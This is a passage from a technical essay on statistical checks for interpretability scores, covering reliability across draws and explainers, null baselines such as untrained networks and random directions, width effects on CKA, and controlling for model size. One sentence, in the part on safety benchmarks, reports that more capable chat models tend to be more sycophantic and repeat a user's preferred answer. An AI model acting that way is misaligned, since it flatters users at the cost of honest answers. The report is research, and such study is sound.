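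Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs. The choice of design accounted for at most 3 per cent of the variance in seven of the eight combinations of model and score, and for 15 per cent in the eighth, detection on Apertus-8B. The corpus, draw, explainer and wording together accounted for far more in every case. These shares are approximate because the experiments only partly overlapped, and comparing the sum of four sources with a single source favours the four. For simulation, though, the draw alone accounted for about half of the variance, so a difference between two papers' simulation scores could easily come from the example texts. The study used only one scorer, so it couldn't measure how much the scorer matters.

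### Agreement between explainers and between experts

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool that treats agreement between explainers as a sign that a feature's description may be trustworthy. They used it to check 16,384 SAE features from Gemma-2-9B, with descriptions by three language models. They don't report an ICC for the explainers, so their work can't confirm the explainer row above. They warn that explainers may agree because they share biases, and they asked three human experts to sort features into categories such as "well explained" and "noisy".

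Agreement between pairs of experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was between 0.48 and 0.66. The experts disagreed systematically, mainly because some were stricter than others about calling a feature well explained. Kim and colleagues then compared the labels with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had labelled with help from a language model. Pooling the three experts' labels raised macro-F1, a measure of correct classification (1 is perfect), from about 0.4 for a single expert to 0.62. Most of the gain came because the three experts together labelled more features by hand, where a single expert had relied on an automatic classifier. This added a net 158 correct labels, while majority voting, which averages out disagreement, added only 9.

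### When averaging helps

If errors are independent from one repetition to the next, averaging cancels some of them. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of n repetitions, where r is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The fuzzing score on Pythia-160M has a reliability of 0.35 across draws. Averaging seven draws would raise it to 0.79, and averaging eight would raise it to 0.81. Detection has a reliability of 0.18 and would need 19 draws to reach 0.8. Simulation would need about 30, even after the correction for shifts.

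The formula overestimates reliability when the same error recurs across runs. For Kishore's simulated grades, it predicts that five runs would raise reliability from 0.74 to 0.93, but the actual figure is 0.78. No number of runs would raise it above 0.80, because repeating the same wording with the same model doesn't average out the errors they introduce. The researcher also has to vary the wording and the model.

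Even varying every condition doesn't remove a bias that all the conditions share. Kishore built such a bias into the simulation by making all three models favour longer texts. An average over four wordings and three models had a reliability of 0.93 and correlated 0.88 with human grades, yet it overrated texts by 0.23 points on a six-point scale for each standard deviation of extra length. In classical test theory, such a bias counts as part of the true score. Scores can also agree because the test doesn't include the relevant cases. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that a random sample of texts may contain none that activate a rare feature, so repeating the check still doesn't test a description of that feature. Some scores even repeat well on untrained models.

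### A procedure for testing reliability

Before choosing a layer, a set of weights or a cutoff, the researcher should set aside some of the prompts and use them only for the final score. The layer that scores best out of 32 on one set of prompts does so partly by chance, so its score tends to fall on new prompts. Mechanistic Validity, a website about standards of evidence in interpretability, says the field's most common reliability failure is using the same prompts to make these choices and to compute the final score.

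The next step is to resample the held-out prompts. In a bootstrap, the researcher draws 500 prompts at random from a set of 500, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score. After many such draws, the middle 95 per cent of the scores form an interval. In a hypothetical example from Mechanistic Validity, a score of 0.87 from 100 prompts has a bootstrap standard deviation of 0.06, so the interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.99. Four times as many prompts would halve the standard deviation and narrow the interval to between 0.81 and 0.93. To compare two models, the researcher should give both the same resampled prompts each time and report an interval for the difference in scores.

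Bootstrapping makes effective rank and other counts of directions come out too low, because a bootstrap sample of 500 prompts contains only about 316 different ones, and repeated rows add no new directions. For these scores, the researcher can instead split the prompts into random halves, score every model on both, and correlate the two lists of scores. If the correlation is 0.70, the Spearman–Brown formula with n = 2 gives an estimated reliability of 0.82 for the full set.

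The choice of which seeds to vary depends on the claim. A fixed model given fixed prompts should return almost the same effective rank every time, so agreement between reruns means little. A claim about a training method requires several networks trained from different seeds. If a language model writes or grades descriptions, the researcher should vary the wording of its instructions and use more than one model.

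An interval reflects only the sources of variation that the researcher included. If every prompt uses the same template, a bootstrap over those prompts can't show that the score would drop from 0.87 to 0.61 on a reworded template. Intervals also stay wide when there are few conditions to compare. With only two explainers, the 95 per cent interval for the ICC of fuzzing on Pythia-160M ran from −0.13 to 0.65.

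Van der Ben and colleagues suggest a minimum ICC of 0.5 and an overlap between top-ranked features of at least twice what chance would produce. At an ICC of 0.5, half of the variance is error, so choosing between two similar models requires a considerably higher ICC.

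## Comparing the score with cases where there is nothing to find

To interpret a score of 0.85, we need to know what the same method returns when the property is absent. Researchers call this value a null baseline. If the baseline is 0.50, the method has found something, but if it is 0.83, almost all of the score comes from something other than the property.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis reported brain regions that predicted emotional situations, because it did not correct for testing many regions at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. AI researchers can easily test whether an analysis does this, because they can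 build such a system themselves.

### Four null baselines

| Null baseline | What stays the same | What is missing | What a score well above it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Activations, sample size, fitting procedure | The link between activations and labels | Overfitting and lucky searches |
| Random directions | The trained model and its activations | The particular direction found | That almost any direction would do |
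| Untrained network | Architecture, tokenizer, input text | Everything learned in training | That the text and architecture are enough |
| Control task | Activations, and a pattern that a classifier can memorise | The property itself | That memorising is enough |

A researcher gets a shuffled-label baseline by reassigning the labels at random, repeating the whole analysis and recording the score. The repeat has to include any search, such as choosing the best-scoring layer. Suppose that with random labels, the AUROC at a single layer varies around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The best of 32 independent layers would then average about 0.58, so the fair baseline for a score from the best layer is 0.58. Researchers also use shuffling to calibrate similarity scores between models and to check steering directions.

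One null score is not enough, because null scores vary too. Méloux and colleagues recommend computing B of them and counting how many are at least as high as the real score:

p = (1 + number of null scores at or above the real score) / (B + 1)

With 20 null scores, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. The same formula works for all four baselines.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's hidden states. A powerful probe might learn the task itself and reveal little about the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to detect this. Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags and used the same tag wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe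 has to memorise them word by word. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

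The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the largest can memorise nearly any labelling. Accuracy and selectivity also rank the layers differently. A linear probe was more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be slightly higher on the first layer because the probe can more easily identify which word is present.

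That explanation also points to a weakness of control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48 per cent accuracy on random tags. This made the probe look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that hidden states can't help with random tags. Each tag depends only on the word, and hidden states contain information about which word is present. Accuracy on the control task therefore depends on the model as well as the probe, so selectivity is easier to interpret when comparing probes on one layer than when comparing layers.

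Researchers can also design a control task to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would produce a correct answer when copied into another run. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes outperformed this control, with AUROC higher by an average of 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B.

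### Untrained networks

Méloux and colleagues compared linear probes on BERT, an early language model, with probes on 100 copies of it with random weights. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but none scored significantly higher than the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers scored significantly higher than the copies. The random copies could do well on sentiment because the probes used an average over each sentence's tokens. Even in a random network, that average partly reflects which words occurred, and a word like "awful" is a strong clue to a review's sentiment.

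In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing, the test with correctly and wrongly marked tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers. The scores differed more in the smallest models.

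In another version, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input vector with fresh noise every time the token occurred, and fuzzing scores fell to about chance. The random networks' high scores therefore seem to depend on each token having a consistent vector. They also measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. In trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, but in random models they did not. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* similarly noted that the random-model features shown in the paper's appendix respond to single tokens, which are the easiest kind to describe.

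These scores may therefore be correct. A feature that responds only to the word "span" is easy to describe, even in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse, since most concepts are absent from most passages, and that random layers preserve this sparsity. If an input is a sparse combination of some directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sparse combination of new directions. In their simulations, random layers even seemed to make some inputs sparser.

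Méloux and colleagues likewise say that information in a random network can be real, and that what matters is how much training adds. They used Pythia-160M's representations of place names to predict the places' coordinates, keeping the trained input vectors but randomising the layers above. The input vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the coordinates, and the output of the random layers still explained 38 per cent. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training those layers did contribute something.

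*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) makes it possible to estimate this contribution for features found in raw hidden-state dimensions. The average AUROC was 0.801 in Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.608 in a random version, 0.763 and 0.603 in Gemma 3-4B, and 0.844 and 0.679 in Mistral 7B. The random networks' margins above 0.50 were 36 to 52 per cent as large as the trained models' margins. The paper attributes this part to similarities between the input vectors. It used only one random seed, so the percentages are rough.

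An untrained baseline can therefore show that a high score is poor evidence of something the model learned, but not that the score is an error.

### Random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one baseline, each feature's direction started at random and could move only slightly during training. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting a concept such as sentiment with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing facts using features.

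However, this baseline is not fully random. Its directions could change during training as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A direction that started perpendicular to a target could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training could align these directions with a target much more closely than chance would.

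Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs whose directions were random and stayed fixed during training. For one SAE design, the share of activation variance that the SAE reproduced fell from 0.85 to 0.58. For another, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to around 0.60, but the concept-detection score stayed at 0.70 in one comparison. Among 73,728 random directions, some will match a concept by chance. This strict baseline suggests that learned directions matter for reconstruction and editing, but that the concept-detection score barely differs between learned and random directions.

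### When the method can fit anything

Scores based on interventions also need a null baseline. In causal abstraction, researchers propose a simple algorithm and test whether a network implements it. They run the network on two inputs, take the part of the hidden state thought to hold one of the algorithm's variables, copy it from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange-intervention accuracy. To find that part of the hidden state, they train an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the hidden state in new coordinates.

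Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under certain assumptions every network matches every algorithm if the map can be any invertible function. One assumption is that the network solves the task, but they also tested networks that don't. In one task, the model completes a sentence about two people with the name of the one who receives something, and the algorithm's variable records which of them is the giver. On this task, non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on Pythia models with random weights.

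In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, the most flexible map had nearly perfect accuracy at every training step, even before the model began to learn the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance. When Sutter and colleagues tested maps on names that were not in the training data, accuracy was low. Testing on new names can therefore show that a map has merely fitted its examples.

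Restricting the map to linear functions does not fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman but has no effect on the output. Another direction controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A linear map can add the two together. Suppose the neuron is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", and the verb direction is −1 for singular subjects. Their sum is then −4 for "man" and +2 for "woman". Changing the sum from −4 to +2 along the diagonal between the two directions adds 3 to each, which moves the verb direction from −1 to +2 and changes "is" to "are". The test would then make it look as if gender controls the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it.

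The paper found such features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. An untrained baseline might not reveal this problem, because it may lack a direction that controls verbs. A better control is to test an algorithm that the trained model plainly doesn't follow, such as choosing the verb by gender, and measure the accuracy.

### A worked example with three numbers

Suppose a researcher finds a "formality" direction in a model by subtracting the average hidden state for casual texts from the average for formal ones. On new texts, positions along this direction have a correlation of 0.48 with people's ratings of formality. Random directions in the same model have an average absolute correlation of 0.38, perhaps because formal texts are longer and length affects many directions. Repeating the procedure on untrained networks gives 0.33.

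| Comparison | Difference | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Score minus random directions (0.48 − 0.38) | 0.10 | This direction tracks the ratings better than a typical direction in the same model |
| Score minus untrained networks (0.48 − 0.33) | 0.15 | Training added something to what the text and architecture provide |
| Random directions minus untrained networks (0.38 − 0.33) | 0.05 | Nothing by itself, because the network and the method of choosing a direction both differ |

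A fourth score, for random directions in untrained networks, would make the last comparison useful. If that score were 0.30, choosing the direction from labelled texts would add 0.03 in untrained networks and 0.10 in trained ones.

Each gap also has to be compared with the spread of the null scores. If the random directions' correlations have a standard deviation of 0.02, the score is five standard deviations above their average. If the standard deviation is 0.08 and the correlations are roughly normal, about one random direction in ten would score at least as high.

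A calibrated score puts the null at 0 and a perfect result at 1:

calibrated score = (score − null) / (1 − null)

The calibrated score is 0.16 with random directions as the null and 0.22 with untrained networks, so it means little unless the researcher names the null. With either null, the direction could still reflect text length or vocabulary rather than formality.

### Matching the null to the claim

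A good null removes only the property that is supposed to explain the score. If it also removes something else, the score can beat the null because of that other difference. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve physical equations. The concepts of interest vary smoothly over space and time, but so do many quantities inside any such network, even an untrained one. Shuffling a concept's values across the grid destroys this smoothness, so every concept beat the shuffled baseline by more than five standard deviations. The study instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as baselines, and required a score above the 95th percentile of their scores. Text has a similar problem because neighbouring tokens are related. When all the tokens in a passage share a label, researchers should shuffle labels between whole passages, not between tokens.

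Random directions can also be too weak a null. Activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, and a random direction that ignores this may have little effect on the output. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) therefore draws random directions that match the covariance of the activations. It also uses shuffled labels to check whether the fitting procedure alone can produce the effect.

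When a score is attributed to training, the right null depends on which part of training is thought to produce it. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) studies how well models' activations predict human brain responses to language. It uses models with random weights as the baseline for testing whether training helps at all. To test whether the content of the training text matters, it compares models trained on children's stories with models trained the same way on code.

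Effective rank doesn't use labels, but a researcher can create a baseline by shuffling each column of the activation matrix separately. This keeps the spread of each dimension but breaks the correlations between dimensions, which usually raises the baseline's effective rank above the real value. An untrained copy of the model provides another baseline. Each model in a comparison needs its own untrained copy, because a wider network can have a higher effective rank even before training.

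## Testing whether the score tracks model size

Width alone can greatly increase a capacity score, even when nothing has been learned. A matrix with 1,024 rows of independent noise has a participation ratio of about 205 if it has 256 columns, and about 819 if it has 4,096.

Model size can also be a common cause of both the score and ability. Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so almost anything that grows with size will correlate with ability. A null baseline can remove the arithmetic effect of size on the score, but it doesn't remove this correlation, so the researcher has to test for the two separately.

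### How width makes unrelated models look similar

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) study the arithmetic in similarity scores, which measure how alike two networks' hidden states are on the same inputs. One of the most common is linear CKA (centered kernel alignment). Take two matrices X and Y with one row for each of the same n inputs, and subtract the mean from every column. Then

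linear CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if Y is a rotated copy of X. If the two are unrelated, one might expect a score near 0.

Suppose that X and Y contain independent Gaussian noise with variance 1 and that both have d columns. Dividing each product by n − 1 turns its entries into covariances and leaves the score unchanged. Gröger and colleagues show that the covariance between a column of X and a column of Y has an expected square of 1/(n − 1). This is tiny, but there are d² such covariances and their squares can't cancel, so they add up to about d²/n. The denominator contains similar chance covariances between the columns of a single matrix, plus d variances close to 1, which makes about d + d²/n. The score for unrelated data is therefore

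(d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, the baseline is 0.2 at width 256 and 0.8 at width 4,096. If the two models have different widths, it is the geometric mean of the baselines for each width.

Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which lowers the baseline. For Gaussian data with unequal variances, the participation ratio replaces d in the formula. A model of width 4,096 with a participation ratio of 100 would have a baseline of only 0.09.

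Width also inflates the score when the similarity is real. Suppose two networks share some signal and would have a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited inputs. With 1,024 inputs and the same kind of Gaussian data, they would score about 0.40 at width 256 and 0.85 at width 4,096. Gröger and colleagues prove that in this setting the score approaches 1 as width grows, however weak the shared signal. The score rises because random vectors in a very wide space are nearly perpendicular, so both networks place all the inputs about equally far apart.

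Neighbour overlap, by contrast, has a chance baseline that does not depend on network width. For each input, the researcher finds the k nearest other inputs in each network's space and computes the share that the two lists have in common. If the networks are unrelated, each neighbour on the first list has a k/(n − 1) chance of being on the second, where n is the number of inputs. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, the baseline is 0.0098.

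### The best match among many layers

Depth inflates similarity scores too, because researchers often search every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 10-layer models have 100 pairs, and the highest of 100 independent, normally distributed chance scores averages 2.5 standard deviations above their mean. A 25-layer model and a 40-layer model have 1,000 pairs, which raises the average to 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so their scores aren't independent and the real inflation is smaller, but it still grows with the number of layers.

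### Permutation calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the inputs. For the networks of width 4,096 with a true similarity of 0.25, the procedure works like this:

1. Compute the score with the correct pairing of inputs, which gives 0.85.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input's row in X sits beside some other input's row in Y, and recompute the score. Do this 200 times. The widths and each network's own geometry stay the same, and only the link between the networks disappears.
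3. Sort all 201 scores and take the 191st from the bottom as the threshold, so that about 5 per cent of the scores lie above it. In this example the shuffled scores barely vary, and the threshold is about 0.80.
4. Compute the calibrated score with the threshold as the null: (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25. A negative result counts as 0.

For the networks of width 256, the calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), which is also 0.25. The calibrated scores are equal because the true similarity is the same.

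When the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, the researcher applies the same shuffle to every layer of the second model, recomputes all the scores, and records the highest. In simulations with unrelated models of 2 to 128 layers, this removed the inflation, but calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum did not.

Gröger and colleagues also checked the width effect in trained image models. They compared pairs of models of different widths within two families, DINOv2 and AugReg, on the same 1,024 images. The threshold had a correlation of 0.88 with each pair's combined width.

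Shuffling breaks every link between the networks, including trivial ones. For example, if both networks separate long captions from short ones, that similarity remains after calibration.

### Do models converge as they improve?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when one network processes images and another processes text. Gröger and colleagues repeated the test of this hypothesis with 1,024 images and their captions. They formed 204 pairs from three families of language models and five families of vision models. For each pair, they took the highest similarity over all layers. The ratio of width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. They correlated similarity with the language models' ranking by ability, before and after calibration.

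| Similarity score | Correlation with ability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (fit after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes row covers only the 48 pairs that involve DINOv2.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the evidence for convergence in overall geometry largely disappears. The second row fits this conclusion, but the correlation for linear CKA is still moderate, at 0.45. The 204 pairs also reuse the same 12 language models, so all these correlations are less certain than they would be with 204 independent pairs.

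Every pair remained significantly more similar than chance, so image and text models do share something. The neighbour-overlap results suggest that better models increasingly place the same inputs close together. The distances between those inputs don't seem to match, because a version of CKA that responds only to very short distances showed no significant similarity for many pairs.

Width can't explain the trend in neighbour overlap, and calibration has accounted for depth. But better language models also tend to be larger and trained on more text, so something that comes with size could still be responsible.

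### Partial correlation

Suppose that across a set of models, a score correlates 0.86 with ability and 0.90 with the logarithm of the parameter count, and that ability correlates 0.92 with the same logarithm. A partial correlation measures how much the score and ability still agree once size is held constant. In effect, the researcher predicts each of them from log size with a straight line and correlates what the two lines fail to explain:

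partial correlation = (0.86 − 0.90 × 0.92) / √((1 − 0.90²) × (1 − 0.92²)) = 0.032 / 0.171 = 0.19

Size therefore accounts for most of the 0.86 correlation. The remaining 0.19 is sensitive to small changes in the score's correlation with size. It would be 0.27 if that correlation were 0.88 instead of 0.90, and 0.09 if it were 0.92. With 20 models, the 95 per cent interval around 0.19 runs from about −0.29 to 0.59. When the score, ability and size are this closely correlated, adding prompts won't help. The researcher needs more models, preferably ones whose ability is unusual for their size.

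Parameter count is a rough measure of scale, because two models with 7 billion parameters may have had very different amounts of training. Controlling only for parameter count leaves that difference in the result, so the calculation is worth repeating while controlling for training compute.

### Comparing models within a family

Comparing models from a single family leaves fewer other differences between them, since they usually share an architecture and much of their training data. Narrowing the comparison in this way can even reverse a trend. For example, three small models might have scores of 10, 12 and 14 and accuracies of 60, 58 and 56 per cent, while three large ones have scores of 20, 22 and 24 and accuracies of 80, 78 and 76 per cent. Higher scores go with lower accuracy within each group, but the correlation across all six models is +0.89. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's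 paradox.

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found it in about 150 image-recognition networks from a contest to predict how well networks perform on new data. One of their scores, alpha, is computed from the weights alone. For each layer, they fitted a power law to the large eigenvalues of the weights' correlation matrix, and alpha is the average exponent across layers. Their theory predicts that better networks have lower alpha.

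In one of the contest's two tasks, alpha fell as accuracy rose among networks of the same depth, which differed only in settings such as batch size and weight decay. When Martin and Mahoney pooled networks of different depths, alpha rose with accuracy. A score based on the size of the largest eigenvalues showed the opposite pattern, rising with accuracy among networks of the same depth but falling as accuracy rose in the pooled set. In the other task, each score had the same trend within groups as it did overall.

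Whether to use the pooled trend or the trend within groups depends on the question. Someone choosing training settings for a network of fixed depth needs the trend within groups, while someone choosing between networks of different depths needs to know how the score changes with depth. The written claim should specify which comparison it concerns.

### A compression score for 18 models

Zang, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Hacking*, compared 18 language models with between 125 million and 32 billion parameters, six from each of the Qwen2.5-Instruct, OPT and LLaMA 3 families. They started from the idea that more intelligent models compress information better, and from an existing score of how compactly hidden states are distributed:

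compression = −½ Σ ln λᵢ

The score is a sum with one term for each eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, and there is one eigenvalue for each dimension of the hidden state. Smaller eigenvalues give a higher score. Zang and colleagues noticed that most of the total comes from directions where the activations barely vary, and they attribute this to noise that looks like compression.

The calculation handles one text at a time and adds 0.00000001 to every eigenvalue so that none is zero. A text of 100 tokens can produce at most 100 eigenvalues above this minimum, and each of the others adds 9.21 to the score. If every token's vector has length 1, then regardless of what the models have learned, a model of width 1,024 must score between about 8,500 and 9,400 on this text, and a model of width 4,096 between about 36,800 and 37,700.

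The published results fit this calculation. Within every family, the original score ranks the models exactly by size. Its rank correlation with size is 1.000 for Qwen and OPT and 0.956 for LLaMA, where pairs of models have the same size and no score without ties could do better. Zang and colleagues proposed three replacements, and correlated all four scores with size and with the average result on six benchmarks of factual accuracy, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. These are the figures for all 18 models:

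| Score | Correlation with size | Correlation with benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original compression | 0.935 | 0.445 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.430 | 0.917 |
| Semantic coefficient of variation | 0.805 | 0.926 |
| Smoothed compression | 0.708 | 0.965 |

The paper does not compute partial correlations or give the correlation between size and benchmarks that the formula requires, but its other figures limit what the partial correlations could be. For smoothed compression, the partial correlation is at least 0.93 whatever the missing value is, so differences in size can't explain its agreement with the benchmarks. For the original score, the partial correlation must be about zero or negative.

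There are other reasons to be cautious about the smoothed score. Smoothing raises every eigenvalue to at least nine tenths of the largest, so the score is roughly half the width multiplied by the negative logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, and still depends directly on width. Zang and colleagues also judged which amounts of smoothing were suitable by how well the score matched the benchmarks on these same models. OPT is an older family than the other two, so a score could do well overall just by separating OPT models from the rest.

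The within-family results help only a little with this last problem. Smoothed compression puts the six Qwen models in exactly the same order as their benchmark results, which differs slightly from their order by size. Among the OPT models, size, benchmark results and smoothed compression all give the same order, so that family can't show whether smoothed compression tracks size or benchmark performance.

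### Choosing a formula that depends less on ability

Tests of behaviour have the same problem. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether benchmarks presented as measures of AI safety mainly measure general ability. They combined a dozen ability benchmarks into one score per model by taking the direction along which the models differed most. They then correlated each safety benchmark with this score across 26 chat models, and with training compute where they could estimate it.

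About half of the safety benchmarks tracked ability closely. ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise moral considerations, had a correlation of 0.82 with both ability and compute. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of 0.81 with ability and 0.83 with compute. By comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. Resistance to sycophancy, which means repeating a user's preferred answer, had a correlation of −0.67 with ability, so more capable models tended to do worse.

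Calibration is the most useful example for anyone designing a score. A model is calibrated if, for instance, it is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident. Two common measures of calibration were compared with accuracy on the same set of exam questions, and the correlation was 0.955 for the Brier score but only 0.20 for the root-mean-square calibration error.

Ren and colleagues explain the gap by splitting the Brier score into two terms. The first is the squared calibration error. The second is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers at a given level of confidence. A model that is always 70 per cent confident and right 70 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one for which both figures are 90 per cent. But the second term is 0.21 for the 70 per cent model and 0.09 for the 90 per cent model, so the more accurate model gets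 a better Brier score. Dropping the second term is better than trying to correct for accuracy afterwards with a partial correlation.

### When size causes the property

All these corrections hold model size constant, which may remove much of the difference that a capacity score should detect. Larger models may really have more capacity because they are larger. Similarly, a vocabulary test will correlate less with reading ability among children of the same age, because vocabulary grows with age. That weaker correlation doesn't show that the test measures age instead of vocabulary.

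Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, builds this point into a statistical model. The data are the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. The average rank correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns predicted each task's results from the logarithm of model size and subtracted the predictions. Size thus accounts for some of the agreement between tasks but leaves much of it unexplained.

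Kearns then looked for a few underlying abilities that could explain the results. A standard analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variance shared by the tasks. Kearns interprets this factor as a stand-in for model size, and proposes an alternative analysis in which size affects the abilities and the abilities affect the test results. It also assumes that results follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. In this analysis, three factors account for most of the shared variance, with 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

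However, Kearns also fitted the S-shaped curve without size, and the split was almost the same, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, rather than the treatment of size. The proposed model also predicted results on unseen tasks with a lower average error than an existing method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was far from statistically significant. Kearns makes no causal claim because the data are observational.

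The causal picture is still reasonable, and it affects how to interpret a low partial correlation. If a score's partial correlation with ability is near zero after controlling for parameter count, the score adds almost nothing to what the parameter count already tells us about ability. That refutes the claim that the score helps choose between models, since their parameter counts are already known, but not the claim that it measures capacity. If size fully determined capacity, even a perfect measure of capacity would give the same result.

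To test whether the score tracks size or capacity, researchers need models of the same size but different capacity, such as untrained copies or networks trained with fewer usable dimensions. Checkpoints saved during training also help, because the model's ability increases while its size stays the same.

The objection doesn't apply to the arithmetic effect. Two matrices of random noise don't become more alike as they get wider, so calibrating for that effect removes no real similarity. A researcher can therefore calibrate first, then report the score's correlation with ability, with and without controlling for model size.

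### Measurement invariance

Psychologists say that a test has measurement invariance if people with the same amount of an attribute get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to. Without it, a difference in scores between groups may come from the test rather than the attribute. Models could be grouped by size or family.

Raw linear CKA fails this condition. In the Gaussian example with 1,024 inputs, a true similarity of t gives these average scores:

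- 0.2 + 0.8t at width 256
- 0.8 + 0.2t at width 4,096

Both the starting point and the slope depend on width. Two narrow networks with a true similarity of 0.5 score 0.60, while two wide ones with a true similarity of 0.1 score 0.82. The score still ranks pairs correctly within each width, so good results in one family don't show that scores are comparable across families. Calibration makes them comparable here because we can find the starting point by shuffling and we know the maximum.

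Nobody knows these lines for effective rank as a measure of capacity, so invariance has to be tested. *Criterion M2 — Invariance*, a page on the Mechanistic Validity website, suggests developing an instrument on one model and applying it to another. In its example, a classifier that works on the weights of GPT-2 Small passes if its accuracy on GPT-2 Medium or Pythia-160M is clearly better than in a random comparison between models. The page also requires that scores not differ significantly between prompt templates, and it rules out claims across architectures without a test of invariance.

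These tests are weak because beating chance on a second model shows only that something carries over, and a score of 200 could still mean different things in the two models. A difference between templates can also fail to reach significance just because the sample is small. It is better to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check that every value in the interval around the estimate is smaller than that.

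A stronger test is to make the same known change in both families. A researcher could train versions of each architecture with a quarter, half and all of the usual dimensions available and plot effective rank against the number of usable dimensions. If the two lines coincide, that supports comparing raw scores across the families. If they are parallel but one is higher, the researcher can compare changes in the score, such as how far each model's score falls after compression, but not the scores themselves. If the slopes differ, even the changes aren't comparable without rescaling.

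## Testing whether the score tracks text length or sample size

Even when model size stays the same, a score can depend on how many tokens or prompts are used to compute it. One model can get very different scores on a 50-token answer and a 500-token answer. A researcher can calculate part of this difference from the score's formula before running any experiments. Language models' wrong answers also tend to be longer than their right ones, so a score that only tracks length can appear to detect errors.

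### How length enters the formula

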